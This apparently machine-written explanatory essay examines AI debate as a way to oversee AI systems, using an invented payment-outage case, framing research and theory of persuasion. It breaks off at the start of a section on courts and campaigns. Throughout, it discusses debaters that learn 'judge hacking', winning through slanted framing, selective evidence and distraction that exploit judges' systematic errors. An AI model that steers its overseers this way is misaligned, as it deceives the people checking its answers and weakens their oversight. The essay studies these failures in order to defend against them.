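# Framing and slanted advocacy in AI debate: how presentation sways judges, and whether debate can resist it

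## Debate as oversight, and the difference between framing and content

Debate is a proposed method for overseeing AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right, and the debater who argued for it earns a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that competition would favour the truth, since each debater gains by exposing what is false in the other's case.

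A debater can also gain an advantage without saying anything false, by choosing which facts to mention, putting the helpful ones first and describing them in words that favor its side. A judge swayed by those choices may pick the wrong answer after reading only true sentences. The reliability of debate depends on how often that happens and whether an opponent's replies can prevent it.

### Why overseers need help

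Companies already train language models on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers of that kind. The method needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and Irving and colleagues point out that people can't do this for every task. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as sorting pictures. They can't show a robot how to do a backflip, but they can recognise a good one. On harder tasks, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to notice.

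*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk about research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of asking a model for molecules that might treat a new disease. The model may well combine the literature better than any chemist, but its answer is of little use if nobody can tell when it is wrong. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists what goes wrong when people judge such answers directly. People have biases. They also lack expertise for some questions, such as whether an injury amounts to malpractice, which requires knowledge of both medicine and law. Other problems, such as designing the best transit system, are too large for anyone to think through.

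Debate makes the judge's job easier by rewarding a second AI system for finding the flaw, so the judge only has to recognise it once that system points it out. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that debate still depends on the judge recognising the flaw, which a judge can fail to do.

### One debate, step by step

Suppose an online shop's payment page went down for forty minutes one afternoon. The manager wants to know why and cannot read the server logs, but two AI systems can.

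One debater has to argue that a software update installed that day caused the failure, and the other that a surge in customer traffic did. In the original proposal, the debaters chose their own answers and could choose the same one, so nobody had to defend a falsehood. Later experiments assigned each debater an answer, including those by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and by Liu and colleagues. Assigning answers guarantees a disagreement and lets a researcher who knows the truth count how often the correct answer wins. It also makes one debater defend a wrong answer, and that debater's best option may be to present it favourably.

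The debaters then take turns. Irving and colleagues wanted short statements up to a fixed limit, with each reply attacking the point just made, so that the debate follows one line of argument instead of covering every consideration. Debaters can support their claims with evidence that the judge can inspect, which in the shop's case might be a line from the log. Bowman mentions links to scientific papers and code that the judge can run.

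After the last turn, the judge gives a verdict, either a plain choice or a probability. Michael and colleagues asked for probabilities so that a judge who had learnt little could express low confidence. Bowman wants the judge to stay at fifty-fifty when one debater has argued much better but still not proved the case.

The verdict sets the reward, and one debater gains what the other loses. If the manager is 75 per cent confident that the update was to blame, the debater on that side gets a small positive reward and its opponent gets a small negative one. Neither reward depends on what actually happened to the server.

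Over many debates, reinforcement learning makes each debater more likely to use the kinds of arguments that won. Human verdicts are too slow and expensive to provide all the training signal, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict them and using its predictions in place of most human verdicts. A developer can also use an AI judge from the start, which is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). After training, a user can ask a question and take the debater's opening answer without holding a debate. The verdict on one payment page therefore matters less for settling that case than for how it changes the debaters' later behavior.

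Random mistakes by the judge mostly cancel over many such lessons, but a *systematic judge error*, a mistake the judge makes predictably on some kind of question or argument, persists however many verdicts a developer collects. A debater can learn to win by exploiting that error instead of by being right, which is called *judge hacking*. Bowman names this as one of the remaining doubts about the method, since people may keep going wrong on some topics or types of argument no matter how often someone corrects them.

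Experiments have used human judges and model judges, but neither reproduces the intended situation, in which a person oversees an AI system far more capable than any human. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two substitutes. Researchers can hide information from the judge, such as the text the questions are about. This leaves the judge's reasoning intact but omits a powerful debater's other advantages, such as persuasiveness. Researchers can also have a weak language model judge a stronger one, but the weak model may follow the arguments too poorly for its verdicts to be more than noise.

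Researchers study what an opponent contributes by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which a single consultant argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In the version Bowman describes, the judge can question the consultant, who is rewarded only if the judge accepts that answer. The consultant's slant goes unchallenged unless the judge asks the right question. In a debate, the opponent has a motive to challenge it but also presents a slanted case.

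### A premise about lies

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, they argue, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They prove what debate could achieve with an idealised judge, and leave the question of human judges to experiment. The first worry they list is *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Because of this bias, a debater who starts from a popular error may be very hard to refute.

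Irving and Askell built a research programme around that worry. They expect debate to amplify a judge's existing tendencies. A judge who has a bias but is willing to adjust when someone reveals it should end up judging better than before. A judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and training will make them more skilled at doing so. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but they call this only an intuition and do not know which side of the threshold people are on. One of their questions for social scientists is whether people would judge better if debaters had to frame their arguments in calm, factual statements. They allow that the opposite could be true.

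Whether debate favors the truth also depends on the type of question. When debaters disagree about the solution to a system of equations, anyone can check who won. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts this with vaguer questions, such as which of two immigration policies is better for society, where misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

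All of this concerns lies, but a slanted account need not contain one. If a debater invents a log entry, its opponent can produce the real log, but the opponent can answer a true, one-sided account only with other true statements, which the judge must weigh against it. Irving and colleagues anticipated statements that mislead without being lies, and suggested telling judges to punish any that the opponent exposes. This instruction is sensible, but the judge still has to recognize that a true statement is misleading before punishing it.

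### The same fact in other words, or other facts

The *content* of an argument is the facts and inferences it offers, which ought to affect the verdict. Its *framing* is how a debater presents that content, including selection, order, wording, length and tone. *Slant* is framing chosen to favour one side without stating anything false. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025), an encyclopedia entry on political communication, distinguishes *equivalence framing*, which states the same fact in logically equivalent words, from *emphasis framing*, which highlights different aspects of an issue.

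The best-known demonstration of equivalence framing is a question about an epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One had a certain result, and the other had a one-in-three chance that everybody would live and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die. When students read that "200 people will be saved" under the certain programme, 72 per cent of 152 chose it. When a second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under it, which is the same result, only 22 per cent chose it. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people tend to avoid risk when thinking about gains and accept it when thinking about losses.

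In another pair of problems from the same article, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 students to make two choices between gambles, and 73 per cent picked a combination strictly worse than one that only 3 per cent picked. When a new group of 86 students saw the gambles in each combination added together, all of them chose the better combination. So at least some framing errors disappear once someone sets out the equivalent description, and an opponent in a debate has a strong incentive to do that.

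Emphasis framing can't be corrected so easily. In Brugman's example, one politician discussing homelessness talks about children's right to a safe home, while another talks about what shelters cost the public. Both may be right, and neither statement can be calculated from the other. Critics of emphasis-framing experiments object that the audiences heard different content, so framing alone may not explain the difference in their opinions. Defenders answer that politicians and journalists argue this way in practice. According to a review that Brugman cites, about nine in ten of the frames in political communication experiments are emphasis frames. AI debaters are in much the same position as the politicians, because they also have a side to defend and a lot of evidence to choose from.

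Slant takes several forms, and an advocate can combine them. The simplest is selection, where the debater mentions the facts that help its case and leaves the others to its opponent. Order matters because people tend to adjust later judgements towards what they heard first, which is called anchoring. A debater can also choose loaded words, saying a payment page "collapsed" rather than "stopped". Readers may think a longer answer is better even if the extra sentences add nothing, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence of this in both people and language models. Technical jargon can make a debater seem expert, and a confident tone can hide how uncertain the evidence is.

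A debater can also present a weak inference as a strong one, for instance by treating an event as the cause of whatever came after it. This doesn't fit neatly under the definition of slant, because a sentence that says "therefore" when the conclusion doesn't follow is arguably just false. A careful debater avoids writing that sentence by putting the two facts next to each other and letting the judge infer the connection.

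### Six facts about a failure, told twice

In the invented case of the payment page, both debaters accept six facts:

1. An engineer installed an update to the payment program at 14:00.
2. The update changed the way the program connects to the customer database.
3. The page worked normally until 16:10, then failed, with traffic 30 per cent above the usual level for that hour.
4. Traffic had reached the same level on two earlier days that month, and the page had kept working.
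5. At the moment of failure the database had no free connections left.
6. Engineers removed the update at 16:40 and restarted the database at 16:45, and the page came back at 16:50.

The debater who blames the update might say: "Just 130 minutes after an engineer changed how the payment program connects to the database, the database ran out of connections and payments collapsed. Equally heavy traffic had caused no harm on two earlier days. Engineers removed the update, and ten minutes later customers could pay again."

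The debater who blames the surge uses the same facts: "With the update in place, the page worked normally for more than two hours. It stopped when traffic climbed 30 per cent above its usual level and the database had no connections left. Engineers restarted the database, and five minutes later the page was back."

Every sentence in both accounts is true. An ideal judge would ignore some of the differences between them and use others.

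| Difference | Blaming the update | Blaming the surge | What an ideal judge does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from update to failure | "just 130 minutes" | "more than two hours" | Ignores it: the interval is the same |
| Verb for the failure | "collapsed" | "stopped" | Ignores it: the event is the same |
| Traffic | Equally heavy on two earlier days, with no failure | 30 per cent above usual | Uses both facts, which together count against the surge as the whole cause |
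| What the update changed | Database connections | No mention | Uses it: it links the update to the shortage of connections |
| Recovery | Ten minutes after the update came out | Five minutes after the restart | Notes both and learns little, because either step could have worked |

Together, the two accounts contain all six facts. A judge who pooled them and ignored the wording would reach the same verdict as someone who had read the numbered list, and would probably lean towards the update. Debate ought to deal with slant in this way, with each side supplying the facts that the other omits. It goes wrong if the manager finds one recovery story more gripping than the other and takes it as proof.

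No definition will fully separate framing from content, because choosing which facts to present is part of both. Suppose the debater who blames the update runs out of turns before mentioning the two earlier busy days. If its opponent leaves them out too, that is framing, but it also means the manager has five facts instead of six. If the manager then leans towards the surge, style may have nothing to do with it, because the manager may be reasoning correctly from an incomplete record.

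A listener can learn something even from a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, call two descriptions *information equivalent* only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them. Someone who reports that two-thirds of voters back a policy, rather than that a third do not, probably likes the policy, and a listener who respects their judgement may be right to view it more favourably as a result. Sarah Fisher of University College London adds that people often do not realise that two descriptions fit the same thing, in which case reacting differently to them is not necessarily irrational.

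These arguments excuse much everyday framing, but a judge can rely on the hint in a debater's wording much less when sides are assigned. The debater assigned to blame the surge would have chosen wording that supports that explanation whether or not it was true. The debater's omissions may reveal more, because it would presumably have given a good answer about the two earlier busy days if it had one.

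### Measuring the framing shift

The *framing shift* is the change in a judge's choices when the framing changes and the underlying facts do not. To measure it in the shop's case, a researcher would write a plain version of each side's argument and then prepare two debates, one that slants only the case against the update and one that slants only the case against the surge. The same six facts appear in both. Suppose that 100 people judge each debate, and that 70 blame the update in the first and 54 in the second. The gap of 16 points combines a push in each direction, so the average shift towards the slanted side is half of it:

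framing shift = ½ × (70% − 54%) = 8 percentage points

The researcher has to slant each side in turn. If only the side with the right answer were slanted, the shift towards it would look like an improvement in judgement.

Liu and colleagues, who measured a shift of 8.6 points in this way, generated their debates from two plans. A content plan set each debater's arguments and evidence, and a style plan set how the debater would present them. The plans did not fully separate content from style. The long-winded debates contained an extra supporting reason, and the anchoring debates moved information to a different place in the argument. Both changes affect content as well as style.

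Another way to measure sensitivity to framing is to count how often a judge changes its decision. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 24,000 dilemmas from ethics, medicine, law and personal obligations, had them rewritten with the facts intact, and recorded how often a language model changed its decision. The model read one scenario and chose between two options, without any debate. Because rewording alone can also change a model's decision, the researchers tested neutral paraphrases too. Descriptions that appealed to particular values, such as care for others or free expression, flipped 36 to 47 per cent of decisions across three small models, compared with 18 to 22 per cent for neutral paraphrases.

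More vivid wording flipped 9 to 17 per cent, no more than paraphrase did, although its flips more often came with a large change in the model's stated choices over repeated runs. Without the paraphrase comparison, readers would have overestimated the effect of vividness. The half-difference in the shop example handles this noise differently. Random switches move about as many judges one way as the other, so they largely cancel out and leave only a tilt towards the slanted side.

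## What theory says about slanted argument

Mathematical guarantees for debate can hold when a judge makes random mistakes, but not when the mistakes are systematic. Computer scientists have proved that a debate can settle enormous problems while a person checks only a few small points, but their proofs assume the person's answers on those points are correct. Economists have studied how rival advocates influence listeners who are easier to fool by choosing which facts to disclose and how to interpret those facts.

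### From a long argument to one small question

In the shop's case, the debater blaming the update might have an argument a million steps long, covering every database connection that the payment program opened and closed that afternoon. The manager can't read it all. In a *recursive* debate, the debater splits the conclusion into, say, ten smaller claims that together imply it, and the opponent picks one to dispute. The debater splits that claim into ten more, and they repeat this until, after six rounds, they reach a single step, because ten to the sixth power is a million. The manager may only have to decide whether one line of the log shows the program releasing a connection.

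If the conclusion is false, at least one of the ten claims beneath it must be false too, and the same holds at every level below. An opponent who can find the false claim at each level will lead the manager to a false step. If the conclusion is true and the debater has split it honestly, there is no false step to find. But an opponent may know that a long argument is wrong without being able to locate the mistake, a difficulty called *obfuscation*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a version of recursive debate to reduce it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

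Complexity theorists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof, in which powerful but untrusted parties try to convince a weak verifier who checks only a small part of the work. Irving and colleagues used the analogy to show that, with ideal debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

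Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer, a judge needs to inspect at most log *s* + 3 bits of the debate. With base-2 logarithms, that is about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates and about 33 for a billion. Debate is attractive as a method of oversight because the judge has so little to read, but this also means that the verdict rests on very few answers, and a single wrong one can reverse it.

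*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states its formal guarantee in terms of a human judge's answers. Its protocol has two debaters and a verifier who can put a limited number of questions to an *oracle*, which stands for the judge. The protocol has *completeness* c if the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least c when its defender argues honestly, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It has *soundness* s if the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most s when the opponent argues honestly, even if the defender has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater also needs only a feasible amount of computation, so telling the truth takes less computation than lying.

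In this definition, "true" means true according to the oracle. The theorem compares the verdict with the result an overseer would get by carrying out the full computation and asking the human whenever it calls for human judgement. If the human would answer one of those questions wrongly, the full computation contains the same mistake, and a flawless debate reproduces it.

A majority vote can correct careless mistakes. If each person has a 70 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others, a majority of 21 people will be right about 97 per cent of the time. But if a debater words the question so that each person's chance falls to 30 per cent, the majority will be wrong about 97 per cent of the time, and asking more people makes a wrong majority more likely.

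Framing is an error of this second sort. Giving Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problem to a thousand more students would have measured the gap between answers to the two wordings more precisely, but would not have closed it. In a debate, the debaters also choose which small question the human sees and how to word it. Even if framing rarely sways people, training a debater to win rewards it for finding the questions where framing does.

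Irving and colleagues hoped that short statements would protect the judge, since they thought a single short sentence was unlikely to take over someone's mind and an opponent could point out the attempt. That seems reasonable for elaborate manipulation, but framing can take only a few words, as the two versions of the epidemic problem show. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute give a better reason for optimism. In an ordinary debate, a dishonest debater can hide one bad argument among many good ones, whereas in a recursive debate it can lose on any single inconsistency. Sceptics reply that two debaters much cleverer than the judge might still end up competing to manipulate the judge.

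### An allowance for unknown errors

In May 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way for debate to tolerate some systematic error. He assumed that the human answers at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, rather than none, and that nobody knows which answers are wrong. He measured this fraction under a probability distribution μ, which gives the chance of drawing each question.

The debate is lopsided. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a set of questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them he can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. His only restriction is that the set must be small. If R(x) = 1 marks a question x that Bob has chosen, then

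Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, with x drawn from μ.

With 1,000 equally likely questions and an ε of 1 per cent, Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's case depends on one line of the log, Bob overwrites the answer about that line and wins, even if the human read it correctly. But if she can point to eleven separate questions, each enough to settle the matter in her favour, Bob cannot overwrite all the answers and she wins. She also deserves to win, because the human is wrong on at most ten questions, so at least one of her eleven answers must be right.

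If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on an ε fraction of questions. This would stop a debater whose case depends on one loaded phrase, provided people misread no more than that fraction of questions. The same condition also means a true statement loses if its only support is a single narrow chain of evidence. A win for Bob therefore shows that Alice had no robust argument, but her claim may still be true.

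Bob's choice is hard to write down because he has to decide whether to mark each question anyone might ask. Irving's solution was to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and ask Cliff about each question as it comes up. The overseers reset Cliff to the same saved state every time, so he can't adjust his answers as the debate goes on. They also draw sample questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff must have worked out a great deal in advance. Irving thought that building him up gradually might help but didn't know how to do it, because different branches of the argument can lead to the same question. He was also unsure how much of the result would still hold if Alice and Bob had limited computing power.

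### Which questions count

The argument now depends on the choice of μ, the distribution of questions. It could be the natural distribution, roughly the questions people ordinarily face, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters actually put to the human. Irving warned that the two could be wildly different. For example, if people were wrong on one ordinary question in a hundred and debaters learned to ask only questions of that kind, the human would be wrong throughout the debate despite being accurate in daily life.

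If μ is the natural distribution, the strange questions that debaters prefer may have a total probability below ε, and Bob can then overwrite all of them, including those that an honest Alice needs. If μ is the debaters' own distribution, an overseer can at least observe it, but the assumption that people err on only a small part of it becomes much stronger, because the debaters have been looking for questions that people get wrong. Framing makes this worse because wording is part of a question, so a debater can ask about an ordinary subject that people understand well in wording that they handle badly. For example, "Did the page fail 130 minutes after the update?" and "Did payments collapse just 130 minutes after the update?" are about the same event.

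Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many important questions have no known right answer to compare with the human's. One of Irving's two replies was that an overseer can sometimes get a better answer by giving a team of experts more time, and use it to estimate how often ordinary answers are wrong. This still requires knowing μ, and it counts only the errors that extra effort removes, so it would miss a framing that sways the experts too.

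Irving's other reply was to choose ε by how much error the system can tolerate. Developers would raise it until debate stopped making progress on the task they cared about, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". The method finds the largest allowance for error that leaves debate useful, but there is no reason to expect people's actual error rate to fall below it.

Dai also offered an analogy in which the human is replaced by an oracle that always correctly reports whether a computer program will halt or run for ever. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program halts, and μ covers all programs equally. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on this program, so Bob can overwrite all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle. Dai assumed that Bob makes his choice after seeing the question, as he does in Irving's version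 with Cliff.

The objection also applies to any specialised subject. Questions about one shop's database are a negligible share of everything people might ask, and Bob could reject all of them. Restricting μ to questions about databases would stop him, but someone would then have to defend the claim that people rarely err about databases. I think the example shows that ε can't be a general figure for human reliability.

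Dai worried more broadly about questions unlike any the human has met before. People answer such questions in a confused way or need slow philosophical reflection, and it can be hard to talk them out of a wrong idea once they accept it. Irving answered that a protocol should report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from the kinds of questions people know. He compared this with Newtonian physics, whose limits physicists could describe before they had relativity or quantum theory to replace it. Debaters might likewise show that a question lies outside the range where human judgement is reliable, even if no human could follow the correct answer. Dai doubted that anyone can define that range for philosophy. Irving accepted that if most of the important questions fall outside it, the method won't be competitive with less cautious ones.

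### Juries that don't share a weakness

Another option is to replace the single judge with a diverse jury. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata analysed systematic judge errors. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues showed that such errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argued on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

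Diversity matters because a vote corrects only the mistakes that jurors don't share. If three jurors are each wrong on a different tenth of all questions, with no overlap, at least two are right on any given question and the majority never errs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8 per cent of questions. If a shared bias makes all three wrong on the same tenth, the majority is wrong on 10 per cent, and adding more jurors with that bias doesn't help. Voudouris and colleagues predicted that voting would preserve a shared bias.

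An accuracy of 97.2 per cent is an average over questions that nobody chose with the jury's weaknesses in mind. A debater who can find the 2.8 per cent of questions that the jury gets wrong, and steer the argument there, wins every time. Voudouris and colleagues therefore regard worst-case robustness, over all the claims that an adversary could reach, as crucial. Carro and colleagues, who tried panels of human and model judges, acknowledge that their debaters argued fixed claims and so tested only the average case.

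Framing seems hard for juries to correct because it tends to sway many people in the same direction. A jury drawn from Tversky and Kahneman's students would probably have changed its vote when the wording changed. Jurors from different backgrounds, or a mixture of people and AI models, would help only if the same wording swayed them in different directions. Voudouris and colleagues left open how to choose such a mixture, how much weight to give a juror's confidence, and whether jurors should discuss the case before voting.

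### Choosing among true statements

Selective argument can mislead even a judge who makes no reasoning mistakes. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey study a simplified contest called a *feature debate*, in which the world is a long list of features and each argument reveals the value of one. They leave out lies, reasoning that an opponent would expose them and the judge would punish them. The judge starts with accurate expectations, updates correctly on every feature revealed, and stops after each debater has had N turns. The judge is naive only in treating the revealed features as if they had come up by chance, when each debater picked them to win.

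If each debater has enough turns to reveal N features and the answer depends on at most N, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal every relevant feature whatever the other does. This guarantee can fail with one more relevant feature. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with N + 1 relevant features on which the debate ends as far from the truth as possible, and they describe three ways this kind of failure can arise.

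Some questions are unfair because one side has more to prove. Suppose a claim is true only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge initially gives each an independent 50% chance. The honest debater has time to establish three. Although the claim is true, the judge's confidence in it rises only from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 128, and the other debater only had to avoid mentioning the remaining seven conditions. A debater defending the safety of a complicated system might be in this position.

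Other questions are unstable. The answer might depend on whether the number of features present is odd or even, so every new feature reverses it. A judge who expects no more surprises will be confident after each turn, then change sides after the next. Irving and colleagues had proposed checking for this by asking the judge's opinion at several points in the debate. If late statements still swing that opinion back and forth, debate isn't working.

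In distraction, the tactic most familiar from human argument, a debater reveals an alarming fact that has an innocent explanation, and its opponent must use a turn to explain it. Kovařík and Carey show that a debater can make one such fact take up several turns, and so stall until the judge runs out of patience, even though every statement in the exchange is true.

Selection is less damaging when the pieces of evidence are independent, as they roughly are when someone lists the pros and cons of a car. Each piece then contributes a fixed amount to the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds in favour of an answer, so the judge can add the pieces up. Each debater's best strategy is to present its strongest evidence, and the remaining error comes from evidence the debaters had no time to mention.

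A short debate favours the side whose evidence comes in a few large pieces, even if each debater argues as well as possible and the judge calculates perfectly. For example, a judge might start at even odds, which is zero in log-odds, with one striking fact for "yes" worth 2 and six modest facts for "no" worth 0.5 each. All the evidence together comes to 2 − 3 = −1, or a 27 per cent chance of "yes". If each debater has only two turns, the judge hears the striking fact and two of the modest ones, reaches 2 − 1 = +1, and puts the chance at 73 per cent. Six turns each would remove the error.

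Kovařík and Carey also suggest reversing the speaking order as a simple check, with a changed result serving as a warning sign. In a feature debate, speaking last is never a disadvantage, because nobody can answer the final argument. If judges finish 80 per cent confident in an answer when its defender speaks last and 40 per cent when its defender speaks first, at least one of those figures must be wrong by 20 points or more. They add that in real debates anchoring and framing may favour the first speaker instead, which reversing the order would also reveal. Reversing the order would not reveal loaded wording that works equally well from either position.

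Kovařík and Carey's model reveals little about the effects of wording, since a debater who reveals a feature has no choice of words. They leave biased judges to future work, though they expect failures that are rare with an ideal judge to become normal with a biased one. They consider holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this could be harder to judge than the original question. They are more hopeful about letting debaters make general claims. For example, a debater who says that a brown patch in a photograph is a dog's ear has committed itself to a claim its opponent can test, down to the colour of a single pixel.

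### Rival advocates who disclose facts

Economists asked a similar question about lobbyists and lawyers long before anyone proposed AI debate. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In the paper's model, these parties can withhold facts but can't fake them, because the decision maker can verify whatever they disclose.

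A sophisticated decision maker may not need competition. If a buyer knows that a seller can prove how good a product is, the buyer will read silence as a sign of poor quality. A seller with anything better than the worst product therefore does well to provide the proof. The shop's manager could read a debater's silence about the earlier busy days in the same way, but only if the manager knows that there is something to ask about and what each side wants.

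When decision makers lack that knowledge or that scepticism, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally enough to protect them. Competition can make up for both if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side then wants to disclose the facts that the other wants to hide. Debaters have exactly opposed rewards, so this result is encouraging for debate as a defence against selective evidence. But each debater must know the facts that hurt the other and have enough turns to present them, a condition the feature debates didn't meet.

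### Rival advocates who interpret the same facts

Disclosure does less to settle an argument when everyone already has the facts and disagrees about what they mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies advocates who can't add to the data or change it, but can offer interpretations of it. The listener adopts whichever interpretation makes the data least surprising.

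In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The true account is that the entrepreneur's chance of success has been the same throughout. An investor who began with no idea what that chance was would put it at 57 per cent for the next company. The entrepreneur's advocate says instead that the chance changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, and the estimate rises to 80 per cent. The false account also fits the record better, giving it a probability of 8.3 per cent against 1.7 per cent under the true one, because the advocate chose the turning point after seeing the results.

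An advocate can't make people believe just anything in this way, because a story that fits the data closely can't also change the listener's mind very much. Suppose that the shop's manager starts with even odds between the update and the surge. A story, in this model, is a claim about how probable the afternoon's events were under each explanation. Its *fit* is the overall probability that it gives those events:

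fit = 0.5 × (probability if the update was to blame) + 0.5 × (probability if the surge was to blame)

By Bayes' rule, the manager's new belief that the update was to blame is the first of those two terms divided by the fit. The first term can't exceed 0.5, because it is 0.5 times a probability. A story that raises the belief to 0.9 therefore has a fit of at most 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. It reaches that maximum only if it says the events were certain if the update was to blame and had a one-in-nine chance if the surge was. A story that says the events were bound to happen either way has a fit of 1, but it leaves the manager's belief at 0.5.

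| Probability of the events if the update was to blame | Probability if the surge was to blame | Fit | Resulting belief in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1/9 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that, in general, the best fit a story can have is 1 divided by the largest factor by which it multiplies the listener's belief in any possibility. Stories closer to what the listener already thought can therefore fit better. If the manager had started with a 10 per cent belief in the update, no story that raised that belief to 90 per cent could have a fit above 0.11.

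### What happens when the interpreters compete

When both debaters can offer stories, the one blaming the update proposes the story that leads to 0.75, with a fit of 0.67. Its opponent can answer with a story that leads to 0.30, which has a fit of up to 0.71, and the manager switches. The first debater can then win the manager back with a story that leads to 0.65, with a fit of 0.77. Each winning reply has to lead the manager to a value closer to the starting point of 0.5 than the one before, and the exchange settles only at 0.5.

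Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that this is the only stable outcome when two advocates want to push belief in opposite directions and the listener will consider any interpretation. In their example of a trial, the prosecution and the defence interpret the same evidence, and the jurors reach the verdict they would have reached without it. Collecting more evidence makes no difference if it is equally open to interpretation. Opposed interests helped Milgrom and Roberts's decision maker by bringing out the facts, but here they prevent the jurors from learning from the facts.

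In AI debate, this failure would let the judge's prior beliefs decide the winner, rather than the debaters' eloquence. If the manager already thought that surges cause most failures, the debater assigned to blame the surge would win whatever the logs contained. Over many rounds, training would reward debaters for matching the judge's prior beliefs instead of for being right, which is close to the belief bias that Irving and colleagues worried about when they proposed debate.

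The honest side also has a reason to exaggerate. Real events involve chance, so an accurate account rarely makes them look inevitable. Suppose the shop's failure truly had a 30 per cent chance of unfolding as it did if the update was to blame and a 10 per cent chance if the surge was. The right belief in the update is 0.75, but the accurate story has a fit of only 0.2. A debater could produce the same belief, with a fit of 0.67, by claiming that the events were certain if the update was to blame and had a one-in-three chance if the surge was. In the entrepreneur example, Schwartzstein and Sunderam find an inaccurate story that leads to the correct belief and fits 29 times better than the accurate one. A rival free to offer any interpretation can persuade the investor that the chance of success is 99 per cent if the advocate insists on the accurate account, but at most 76 per cent if the advocate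 uses the inaccurate one.

Under their model, the advice to give debaters more time also doesn't always hold. In a feature debate, more evidence brings the judge closer to the truth. But when evidence is open to interpretation, more of it gives an advocate more patterns to choose from and makes the true account look less likely by comparison. Facts with only one reasonable reading have the opposite effect, and enough of them will lead the judge to reject any false story.

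The result doesn't predict how actual debates will go, because it assumes a listener who can't think of an interpretation unaided, has no view on which kinds of story are plausible in general, and judges stories only by how well they fit the data. The listener also doesn't discount a story because its author has a stake in it or had already seen the data. Later experiments in which one person interprets financial data for another found that people are susceptible to this kind of persuasion, but they don't show that people are as credulous as this listener.

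Schwartzstein and Sunderam relax several of these assumptions. If the listener considers only some interpretations, competition weakens the effect of the evidence without cancelling it. A listener can also learn something by blending stories instead of choosing one. The manager would end at 0.64 after weighting the 0.9 story and the "either way" story above by their fit. General suspicion of biased advocates has limited use because it can make the listener respond less to all data, including good evidence. If the jury has time to absorb a prosecutor's story before the defence replies, that story can become the jury's new starting point, and the defence may be unable to undo it.

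Even a slanted story can leave a listener better off than no advice. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion into two components. The information component is the gain from replacing the listener's original interpretation with the true one, and the framing component is the change from replacing the true interpretation with the advocate's. A debate could therefore improve on the judge's unaided guess and still lose much of the possible gain to framing. Comparing verdicts before and after a debate measures only the sum of the two components, so a researcher who wants to isolate the framing component also needs verdicts based on a neutral presentation of the same facts.

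In AI debate, the assumption most open to challenge is that the judge can test a story only against the data it was built to explain. "This was bound to happen either way" implies that a traffic surge of that size would have brought down the page even without the update. The manager can ask about the two earlier days when traffic was equally heavy and the page kept working. Recursive debate is designed to bring up such questions, but this works only if the opponent thinks to raise them and the human interprets the answers correctly.

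## Courts and political campaigns, where two human sides compete

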